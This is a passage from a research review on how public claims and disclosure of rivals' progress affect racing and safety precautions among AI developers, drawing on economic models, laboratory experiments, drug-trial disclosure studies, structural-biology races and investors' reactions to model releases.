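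Under private information, the risk comes mainly from weak competitors, whose choices change little when luck matters slightly more. So as decisiveness falls, the risk drops faster under public information, and at some point public information becomes safer. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, the switch comes when *m* is 6. At that level, a competitor that takes no precautions beats an equally capable one that takes them all 99.8% of the time. In this example, then, public information is more dangerous only when skipping precautions almost guarantees a win. Even then, the difference can be tiny. With these values, if the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information.

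It's hard to say how decisive competition between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows what will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Much AI progress comes from enlarging and refining known methods, which suggests high decisiveness. But developers keep overtaking one another, so a small lead has so far done little to determine who wins. In the model, competitors act on their own beliefs about decisiveness, so a company that expects one lead to be final would behave as if decisiveness were high, even if it is wrong.

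The basic model counts only the winner's precautions, but in AI the runners-up release their systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more, because each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, the safety level under no information is half what it would otherwise be, unless the competitors had been taking more care than needed. They also report a finding by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that a large gap between competitors raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If that is right, a follower that learns it is far behind a hated rival may become more reckless, not calmer as in the simpler models.

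### When firms can respond to what they see

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and at the same time, so none can react to another. When firms can react, visibility may also lead a firm to hold back, because it knows its rival would notice it speeding up.

Fudenberg and Koh study this question in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by adding a delay to their model of racing and pacing. A firm's new capability stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before it becomes visible, earns money and adds to the danger. A firm that starts racing can build a lead during the delay, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the lead is permanent. A longer delay makes it more tempting to start racing.

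In an invented example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The discount rate is 3, safety advances at half the maximum development speed, and disaster strikes at a rate of 0.75 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Under the paper's formulas, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if it never notices. The firms can therefore sustain restraint only if each would quickly notice the other racing.

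The delay matters only when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low, the firms race however well they can see each other. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long the delay is. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so visibility can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Transparency helps in this model by deterring firms from getting ahead, but it does not calm a rival once a firm has done so. At moderate risk, each firm holds back only because the other would race at full speed on seeing it pull ahead. A breakthrough announcement that revealed such a lead would start the race. The model therefore supports regular disclosure of internal progress, but also gives a reason to fear sudden news of a large advance.

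*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models news that a rival has stopped developing, rather than news of its capabilities. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If firms learn of stops too slowly, both may race until disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped first would fall too far behind before its rival also stopped. If they learn fast enough, and each knows that the other is rational, both eventually stop.

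Faster news can do harm when firms distrust each other. In a numerical example by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being willing to stop at all. The firms can still stop together if the news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, but if it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With faster news, a firm loses less by continuing until its rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.6. This example is more relevant to promises to pause than to breakthrough claims, but it suggests that more transparency is not always better.

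### Publishing the findings themselves

A developer can announce an advance, or publish it so that everyone can use it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that publication could greatly slow a race. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They spend a fixed share on safety research, so going faster leaves them less time to learn how to make the AI safe.

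Each company has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the three together. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The company also keeps the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival while bearing only a third of the harm that its extra speed does to the group. If every company immediately publishes every capability finding, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps win the prize. Each finding also advances all three equally, so each company weighs the benefits and dangers of its research in the same proportion as the group would. In Gan's main scenario, the companies then slow to the pace they would choose jointly. AI takes 69 months instead of 18 to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 6% instead of 75%.

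Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the commercial contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model's figures are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more interesting than its size, and it depends on companies publishing everything immediately. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. The first two would restore some of the incentive to race, and the model leaves out foreign rivals.

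This result seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which two teams that know they are level take no precautions at all. But in that model, a level team can win by being slightly more reckless than its rival, whereas in Gan's, a company can't get ahead because its rival immediately shares in anything it discovers. If an announcement reveals how advanced a system is but not how to build it, developers still have an incentive to get ahead, so the 2013 model seems more relevant than Gan's to most breakthrough claims.

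Gan also shows why it helps to consider speed and safety separately, since companies can race harder while becoming safer. If a rule made every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow.

Publicity can also slow firms down by letting them learn from one another's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy an AI system. They may deploy too early if being first is valuable, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But they may also wait and let a rival experiment first. A cautious firm can then learn about safety from the rival's launch without running the test itself, though it can't learn this from a claim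 about an unreleased model.

### How much information matters compared with competition

The number of firms may affect risk more than what those firms know. In the high-enmity example with capabilities from 0 to 2, going from two teams to five raises the disaster risk in the 2013 formulas to 60% with no information and 67% with either private or public information. Knowing rivals' capabilities then makes almost no difference, because teams with so many competitors take few precautions either way. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

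Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts total resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. Each firm would prefer that nobody built it, but no firm gains by holding back alone.

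A public commitment to caution could help in such a race if rivals believe it. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such a commitment by one firm should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, a small amount of restraint by one company makes its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what every company earns anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Both results assume that rivals believe the commitment, which is a strong assumption when nobody outside the company can see the work.

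### From a state of knowledge to a single announcement

Most of these models compare one lasting state of knowledge with another, whereas an announcement is a single message that one developer sends when it chooses. This difference changes what the models imply about announcements in several ways.

Developers are more likely to announce successes than failures, so announcements tend to come from strong teams. In the high-enmity example, publicity raises the average risk from 33% to 42%, but the effect depends heavily on the leader's capability. When the leader's capability is below 1, publicity doesn't change the average risk, because the increases in some races cancel out the decreases in others. When the leader's capability is 1.8, publicity raises the average risk from 10% to 28%. Averaging over all leaders may therefore understate the danger of publicity about strong teams, at least when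 enmity is high.

The effect of a claim also depends on who makes it. In the 2013 model, a leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close, so the most dangerous announcement is one in which a follower shows that it has nearly caught up. An announcement that the leader is further ahead than people thought should make the leader more cautious.

An exaggerated claim can raise the risk of disaster as much as a true one. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.6 and the runner-up's is 0.4. The leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution. If the runner-up claims to be at 1.4, perhaps to impress investors, and the leader believes it, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, even though the runner-up is still far behind. A sceptical leader would discount the claim, and none of these models includes false claims or teams with mistaken beliefs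 of this kind.

How a developer can respond to news about a rival depends on when the news arrives. Armstrong and colleagues hold capability fixed and let only safety vary, which poorly describes a project with years to run. This assumption fits better if the news arrives a few weeks before a planned launch, when the company can no longer improve the model much but can still shorten its tests.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model provide limited evidence about the effect on safety. One is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, hoping that the United States would consider itself too far behind to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation of why this backfired: American officials believed they were behind but had no proof of how far, so they raced, as a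 weak competitor does in the model under private information. The case is evidence that an unproven claim can accelerate a rival. But the United States accelerated by building more missiles, and Emery-Xu and colleagues don't measure whether it took fewer precautions in building them.

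## Laboratory experiments and war games

The models in the last two sections assume that competitors work out their best strategy. Experimenters can put people in a race, change only what they see of their competitors, and record what they do. Several experiments have done this, but they measured effort, not safety. The experiment closest to an AI race let participants choose between safe and unsafe development, but showed them all the same information.

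### Safe and unsafe choices in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people race more safely when recklessness is more likely to lose them the prize. Their preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that these failures prompted.

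The experiment ran online, and the analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. A winner could then lose all its earnings from the race to a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

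Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, companies have a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice. If both companies develop safely for nine rounds, the average length of a race, each earns 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it takes the whole prize unless it loses everything, a 10% risk, and its expected earnings rise to 99 units. But if both choose unsafe development every round, each can expect only 7 units. In the experiment, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group.

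The higher figure for the 10% group is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, after seeing how the others behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The 10% group made significantly more unsafe choices in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

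The clearest exploratory finding is that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. In the fullest regression, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.61) for someone who had just chosen safe development and whose position was average. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 65%. In the preregistered type of regression, the odds ratio is only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. The researchers also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so these figures don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

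The evidence that players take more risks when they are behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice in a regression that includes the player's first move (p = 0.048). Without the first move, the figure is 21% and not significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, with leaders more likely to choose unsafe development again. Simpler regressions, which assume that position has the same effect in all situations, give no sign that players who were behind were more reckless. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. Outside the laboratory, *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no extra risk-taking by professional teams that were behind.

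The experiment can't show how revealing a rival's progress affects racing, because every participant always saw the opponent's progress, last choice and accumulated risk. Participants also reacted to seeing a rival cut corners, whereas a breakthrough claim usually reveals an advance but not the testing behind it.

### Showing and hiding rivals' progress

Experiments on patent races give some evidence of how people respond to being ahead or behind, though their findings about leaders differ. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and followers did not stop competing as the gap widened. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a more recent experiment with complete information, players made the most effort when they were level and the least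 when they were behind.

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) reports an experiment with 96 students that isolated the effect of information about a rival's progress. In each contest, two players had ten periods in which to make attempts at an innovation. Each attempt cost $1 and produced a random quality score, and the player with the best score at the end won $10. Each student played eight contests seeing only their own scores and eight in which a leaderboard also showed the best score so far.

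The leaderboard reduced effort. Pairs made 8.5 attempts per contest without it and 7.5 with it, a fall of 11%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 172 other students in groups of four and a $30 prize, attempts fell by 21%, from 18.8 to 14.9.

Much of this fall came from leaders, who could relax once they knew they were ahead. In the sixth period, leaders with a score of 15 or less made another attempt 42% of the time when they couldn't see their position and 21% of the time when they could. Followers who could see that the leading score was 15 or less tried again 48% of the time. Followers tried less often when the leader was harder to catch. In the last period, 63% of them made an attempt if the best score was 15 or less, but 39% did if it was higher.

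The followers' behaviour is the better guide to how rivals might respond to a breakthrough claim. It suggests that a modest lead keeps rivals working, while a large one discourages some of them. The fall in total effort is less relevant to AI because it depends on the deadline. Hudja and colleagues' theory predicts that the leaderboard would instead increase effort in a long enough contest, and AI developers have no agreed end point.

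### Learning from a rival's success or failure

The students in the leaderboard experiment knew that innovation was possible. Deck and Kimbrough (2017) made this uncertain in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, so their experiment comes closer to testing the effect of news that a breakthrough is feasible. Each of 56 participants could keep $6 or draw a chip from a bag that had an 80% chance of containing some green chips. Drawing a green chip won a share of a $40 prize. Participants decided in advance whether to pay for a second draw if the first failed.

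In one version, 15 of the 20 chips in a good bag were green, and everyone who succeeded shared the prize equally. The table shows what a player who had failed once could infer from news about the other player, and Deck and Kimbrough's regression estimates of how that news changed second attempts.

| News about the other player | Chance that the bag has green chips | Second attempts, compared with no news |
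|---|---|---|
| No news | 50% | – |
| Also failed | 20% | 48 points lower |
| Succeeded | 100% | 11 points higher |

A rival's success halved the remaining prize but proved that the bag was good. A second draw was then worth $15 on average and cost $6, so trying again made sense. News that success is feasible should cause this kind of acceleration when the runner-up can still win something. But it increased second attempts only modestly compared with hearing nothing, because most people who heard nothing tried again anyway, and Deck and Kimbrough don't report a test of that difference. News of failure had a much larger effect.

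These results may help explain why disclosure reduced effort in some of their contests. When every result was public, players also learned of failures and gave up. A breakthrough claim is more like the encouraging news in the bottom row than like full disclosure. But when the prize was winner-take-all, a rival's success left the other players nothing to win.

### When competitors differ in ability

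Field experiments use harder tasks and last longer, but it can be difficult to tell which information mattered. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) ran 44 student contests on Kaggle, a website for data-prediction competitions. Each contest was open to five students, lasted ten days and had a $50 prize. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a public leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 submissions on average, compared with 8 for the others, and their best entries were more accurate.

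Seeing rivals may have sped students up, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of feedback. Students in the contests without a leaderboard received no feedback, even on their own entries, and some may have stopped because they couldn't tell whether their work was improving.

Lemus and Marshall's other approach avoids this problem but relies on a model. They used data from 57 large Kaggle contests to estimate how competitors decide whether to continue, then simulated the same contests with each team seeing only its own scores. Hiding the leaderboard reduced submissions by about a fifth. With a leaderboard, strong competitors stayed longer and weak ones tended to quit sooner, though the estimate for weak competitors was not statistically significant. Without one, a strong team may stop too early because it can't see that its good score isn't enough to win.

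The leaderboard increased submissions most in contests where strong competitors' scores varied widely, since the lead could then change more often. This condition seems to fit the leading AI developers fairly well, since they often overtake one another. The simulated contests therefore give some reason to expect that a breakthrough claim would speed up companies near the frontier and perhaps discourage weaker ones.

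Sharing the work itself can have a different effect from sharing scores. *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) describes a computational biology programming contest with 733 people. Some competitors disclosed their solutions during the contest, and others only at the end. A later account, *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, reports that more people entered, and they worked harder, when disclosure came only at the end, although much of the extra effort went into poorer approaches. Early disclosure let competitors reuse one another's ideas, which probably made original work less rewarding. Most breakthrough claims reveal far less of the method than these competitors did.

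Effort can also fall while results improve. *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, a study of design contests, estimates that feedback weakens competitors' incentives but increases the number of high-quality designs, because designers learn what works. A developer that learns from a rival's claim could move faster without spending more.

### War games

In a war game, people play the leaders of companies or governments, and facilitators decide the consequences of their moves. An AI race game can let players hide a breakthrough, leak it, spy on a rival or ask a government to intervene, none of which is possible in a laboratory experiment that offers only two choices. It can therefore bring out responses that experimenters had not thought to include.

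Such games are weak evidence about how often those responses would occur. Facilitators decide how much a lead is worth and which secrets get out, so if an announcement sets off a race, their rules may be the cause. Players bear no real losses and may prefer an exciting session to a cautious one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running such games. To measure the effect of an announcement, researchers would need many sessions that were alike except for the announcement, with different players randomly assigned to each version.

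### A better test

A better laboratory test could adapt the race that Fernández Domingos and Han built. Each participant would compete against a computer-run company that makes the same advance at the same moment in every race. Only some participants, chosen at random, would hear about the advance. Because the rival's real progress would be identical for everyone, any difference in behaviour between the two groups would come from the news.

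Another group would hear that a company outside the race had made the advance. These participants would learn that the advance was possible without learning that they had fallen behind, so the experimenters could separate the effects of the two kinds of news. The experimenters could also vary each participant's position in the race and the runner-up's prize.

Participants would decide separately how much to spend on development and how long to test, rather than making one choice between safe and unsafe development, and they could quit at any time. The experimenters could then tell whether a rival's claim led participants to speed up development, test less, or become discouraged. In another version, human rivals could send claims that nobody could check, to test whether false claims have the same effect.

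The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 56% of participants would cut their testing without the news and 66% would with it, the experimenters would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than Fernández Domingos and Han had in their three groups combined. Ideally, some participants would be managers deciding in teams for larger sums, since a student or online volunteer playing for a few pounds may respond to a rival quite differently from a company's board.

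## Statistical studies of how firms and investors react to rivals' news

Managers responding to a rival's news have far more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory. But most companies keep their research projects secret until they have something to sell, so outsiders can rarely tell which projects the news led them to start, speed up or stop.

Drug development is the main exception. A new drug normally goes through three phases of clinical trials, which check its safety, then look for signs that it works, then compare it with existing treatments. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. Firms have to register most of these trials publicly, and commercial databases record when each one starts, finishes and reports its results, so researchers can follow a firm's decisions on each project before and after a competitor's news.

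Statistical studies can also separate different kinds of news. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) sorts competing drugs by whether they share a technology, a market or both. A rival's result is mostly news about feasibility if its drug works in the same way as the firm's own, and mostly news about competitive position if the drug works differently but treats the same patients. Claims of AI breakthroughs nearly always contain both kinds of news.

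### News of success

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, track companies' drugs month by month, with 1.6 million observations. They estimate how a firm's chance of starting a Phase 2 trial changes when other firms report results for related drugs. Some of these drugs share a mechanism of action, meaning they act on the same target in the body. Others belong to the same therapeutic class, so they would probably compete for the same patients. The table shows the change in the monthly chance of a new trial, in percentage points, when the number of reported results is one standard deviation higher.

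| Other firms' results | More successes | More failures |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, same mechanism | +1.65 | −1.17 |
| Phase 2, same therapeutic class | −1.08 | +1.86 |
| Phase 3, same mechanism | −2.20 | +2.12 |

A firm becomes more likely to start a trial after a rival's drug with the same mechanism succeeds in Phase 2, because the success makes its own drug look more likely to work. It becomes less likely to start one after a drug in the same class succeeds, mainly because a competitor is now closer to selling to its customers. So news that an approach is feasible seems to accelerate investment, while news that a rival is closer to the market seems to discourage it, as race models predict.

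A competitor's success in Phase 3 discourages new trials even if the drugs share a mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that by then firms have learned most of what they can about the science, and the competitor is one step from approval. If the same holds in AI, an early research result should encourage rivals more than a finished product built on the same idea.

These figures are better evidence of the effects' direction than of their size. A drug has only about a 1% chance of a new Phase 2 trial in an average month, so a fall of 1.08 points would make that chance negative. Even the directions are less certain than they look in the table. The 1.08-point fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and only the main analysis finds both effects at once. Cunningham and colleagues also report four alternative versions of the Phase 2 analysis, each with an added measure of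 other progress, such as how many Phase 3 trials had started. In two of them, success in the same class still discourages trials, but success with the same mechanism no longer encourages them. In the other two, which also let each drug's prospects change from year to year, success with the same mechanism still encourages trials, but success in the same class no longer discourages them.

A firm's reaction also depends on how strong the rival making the announcement is. In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, Yue Zhang studies announcements that a firm has begun an early-phase trial. Zhang finds that firms invest less in a therapeutic area after such an announcement from a strong rival and more after one from a weak rival, perhaps because a strong rival's lead looks harder to close.

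If Zhang's result holds for AI, a claim from a company that others had discounted would prompt more new work than the same claim from the market leader. But Zhang also finds that the response depends on the strength of the firm hearing the news, and the leading AI developers are all strong by the standards of their industry.

### News of failure, and no news

The evidence is clearer that firms also learn from competitors' failures. Krieger follows drugs in Phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014 and measures how often firms dropped a project after a competitor gave up on a related one, allowing for how long projects normally last. The rate more than doubled when the failed drug shared both the technology and the market of the firm's own drug, and rose by 18% when it shared only the technology.

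When a rival's project failed in the same market but used a different technology, firms were on average no more or less likely to quit, even though they had one fewer competitor. Such failures made firms less likely to quit only in markets that had few competitors to begin with. Krieger concludes that learning about the technology affects firms' decisions more than losing a competitor does.

Cunningham and colleagues do find that failures in the same class encourage new trials. This is compatible with Krieger's result, because Krieger measures whether firms abandon projects they have already begun. That measure can't detect encouragement in a firm that would have continued anyway, but an extra trial would show it.

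Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, firms would have kept Phase 2 trials running for 1,683 more project-quarters, or 3.7% longer in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion. AI developers have much less opportunity to save money this way because they seldom announce failures.

Competition can also make firms more secretive. Kao finds that firms become 13% less likely to report their own trial results after a competitor's drug wins approval. A breakthrough claim in AI might likewise lead rivals to reveal less about their own systems, including the problems they have found. Developers would then know less about each other's positions, which matters if restraint depends on that knowledge.

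### When the law makes firms disclose

A firm has a reason to wait if it knows that competitors' results will soon be public. Suppose a trial costs 4, the drug has a 50% chance of working, and a working drug is worth 10. Starting now brings an expected gain of 1. But if a competitor is about to report on a drug that will work if and only if this one does, the firm can wait and run its trial only after good news. Its expected gain is then 3, because half the time it avoids paying for a useless trial.

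Waiting is better only if starting late would not reduce the firm's earnings by much. If a firm that waited could earn just 5 from a working drug, waiting would be worth 0.5, less than starting now.

The Final Rule, a US regulation that took effect in January 2017, made waiting more attractive. It required firms to report the results of most trials within a year of finishing them, even if the drug never won approval. The share of Phase 2 trials with results reported within two years rose from 68% to 78%. Failures accounted for most of the increase, since firms had already been reporting most of their successes.

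Cunningham and colleagues find that drug development slowed markedly at about the same time. The median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days instead of 700. Firms had followed nearly 70% of Phase 1 trials with another trial of the same drug within a year, and this fell to less than 50%. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than 4 active sites on average, compared with about 8 before. (A site is a hospital or other place that recruits and treats patients.)

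These are before-and-after comparisons, so anything else that changed around 2017 could explain the results. New international guidelines on running trials came in at about that time, although Cunningham and colleagues think they changed too little to matter. The slowdown also began early, with trials that started in 2016 already finishing at a rate 29% below those that started in 2010. For trials that started in 2017, the gap was 48%. Firms may have been anticipating the rule, which regulators announced in 2014 and which covered any trial still running when it took effect, but a slowdown with an unrelated cause would look much the same.

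Universities and other non-industry sponsors also had to report more, and their two-year reporting rate rose from around 20% to around 60%, yet their trials slowed little if at all. This supports the waiting explanation over the idea that the paperwork delayed everyone.

Companies also slowed down more when more results were pending. From 2017, a cancer trial was less likely to finish in a given month if many trials of drugs with the same mechanism had ended but not yet reported results. Nearly tripling the number of pending results lowered that chance by roughly 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average monthly chance of 1.8%. Cunningham and colleagues find no such pattern before 2017.

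An earlier law, passed by Congress in 2007, allows a stronger test. It required firms to publish detailed results of many trials, though regulators enforced this weakly at first. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) compare diseases for which companies ran nearly all the trials with diseases for which universities ran many. Medical journals had already pushed university researchers to make their trials public, so the law revealed less new information about the second group of diseases. After 2007, companies suspended more projects and started fewer in the first group than in the second. Hsu and colleagues report that the 2008 financial crisis does not explain the difference.

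They also find that serious adverse events in patients became less frequent for firms more exposed to the law. One likely reason is that firms learned which approaches were dangerous and dropped them. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can both slow investment and improve safety, but it comes from detailed reports that cover failures, which are very different from an announcement of success.

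Firms' reactions seem to depend heavily on how much detail the news contains. Before the 2007 law, firms usually learned only that a competitor had suspended a project, and they became less likely to suspend their own, perhaps because they faced one fewer competitor. Once the law let them read what had gone wrong, a competitor's failure made them more likely to stop. News without technical details may therefore mainly change a firm's view of its competitive position, while the details mainly change its view of what is feasible. Most claims of AI breakthroughs come with few details, so they may mainly affect how developers see their position.

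### Competition and the quality of work

The drug studies mostly measure how fast firms move and how much they invest. The best large study of whether competition makes people less careful comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) analyses about 20,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of the scientists' work, regardless of how important the protein is.

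Hill and Stein predict how many citations each protein structure should attract, using only what scientists could have known beforehand. They compare proteins near the top of this ranking with proteins near the bottom. The high-potential proteins were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams (about 10% did, against 6% of the low-potential ones). Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

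Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein make a comparison with publicly funded consortia, which have little reason to race because they try to map as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The consortia's high-potential structures were also somewhat worse than their low-potential ones, but by a much smaller margin. After subtracting that margin, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months.

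Speed alone does not seem to have caused poor work. On average, the consortia submitted their structures about a year sooner than other scientists, partly because they rarely had a paper to write, and the structures were, if anything, of higher quality.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of news. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that almost certainly no other team was. Those who expected a competitor said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. The reduction was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and for running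 additional ones. Surveys of thousands of researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar results.

These scientists would cut their time by a third but drop few of their checks. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a lot of acceleration and a small loss of safety margin. The true loss may be larger, because scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, and a hurried check may catch less. They were also responding to a competitor's presence, not to news of its success.

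Even a modest penalty for losing can make people hurry. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) find that teams beaten to publishing a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own work, though it received less attention. If a penalty of this size makes scientists rush, AI companies competing for much larger rewards could have a stronger reason to rush.

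The damage in structural biology was mostly repairable because later teams usually produced better versions of the rushed structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this rework has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. AI developers can also correct many faults after release, but they cannot undo harm that a dangerous system has already done.

### Investors

Investors react to AI news within hours, and their reactions are easy to measure. The latest version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers the interest rates, or yields, on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

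Yields fell mainly around model releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. They began to move before the release dates, possibly because outside experts often had early access to the models. Investors therefore seem to treat releases as news about the future of AI.

It is much less clear what investors conclude from this news. In a standard economic model, yields should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they then have less reason to save. Falling yields would mean that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, were less likely. MIT Sloan reported that an earlier version of the study, which covered 15 releases, leaned towards this kind of reading. Andrews and Farboodi now give more weight to other explanations. For example, AI might enrich wealthy people who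 save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds even if growth sped up.

Whatever the explanation, the bond market is unlikely to directly speed up rivals much. A company whose borrowing costs fell by the full 0.1 percentage points would save $10 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

The reaction may also depend on whether the released model is closed or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the bond study by separating the two. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren finds that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. DeepSeek's R1 was open-weight, so averaging it with closed releases could hide its effect. Andrews and Farboodi leave DeepSeek out of their main analysis, and their results changed little when they added it and Meta as a check.

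R1 is better known for its effect on share prices. On January 27, 2025, a week after its release, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17%. The delay complicates an event study, because a researcher has to decide whether the news was the release or the publicity that built up over the following week. Identifying why investors sold is even harder. They may have expected developers to need fewer chips, Nvidia's customers to earn less, or other investors to sell.

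Researchers cannot infer a change in a company's research spending from a change in its share price. Suppose a company worth 100 responds to a rival by spending an extra 5 on research. Its value rises to 103 if investors expect the research to bring in 8, but falls to 97 if they expect only 2. Its value could also fall to 90 with no change in research spending, because investors expect the rival to take some of its customers. To find out whether a claim led developers to speed up, researchers need data on budgets, orders for computing power or the start dates of projects.

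Share prices can influence spending, since a company that sells shares to pay for research raises less when the price is low. But for most of the period since 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had no publicly traded shares. We can therefore learn more from studies of share prices about the companies that supply and fund these developers than about the developers.

### Overstated and understated investment

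A company can also respond to a rival's news by talking more about AI without investing more in it. *Caught up in the AI rat race* ranks US-listed firms against their peers on both the AI investment they report and the AI investment they actually make. A firm in the ninth decile for reported investment but only the fourth for actual investment is overstating, or "AI washing". A firm with the opposite pattern is understating, or "AI hushing".

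Pressure from technologically similar competitors led firms to overstate. The study tests whether the pressure was the cause by using changes in state research tax credits and AI breakthroughs as outside events that increased it. Overstatement was most common among firms that stood to gain most from impressing investors. The effect disappeared among firms with valuable secrets to protect, which suggests that firms talk less freely when competitors could use what they say.

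Firms that overstated under pressure attracted more capital, but they operated less efficiently and produced slightly less AI innovation than firms that reported accurately. A breakthrough claim might therefore prompt exaggerated claims but little extra research. Those claims could mislead other companies into speeding up, and researchers who relied on announced AI spending would count some of the exaggeration as acceleration.

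Most firms in this study use AI but do not build frontier models. The leading developers have more secrets to protect, so they may be less inclined to exaggerate, but their need for outside money gives them a reason to do so.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

Patents limit what a drug firm can gain by finishing second, and US regulators normally grant at least five years of exclusive rights after approval. AI developers have no such protection from one another, so a rival's success probably discourages them less than it does drug firms.

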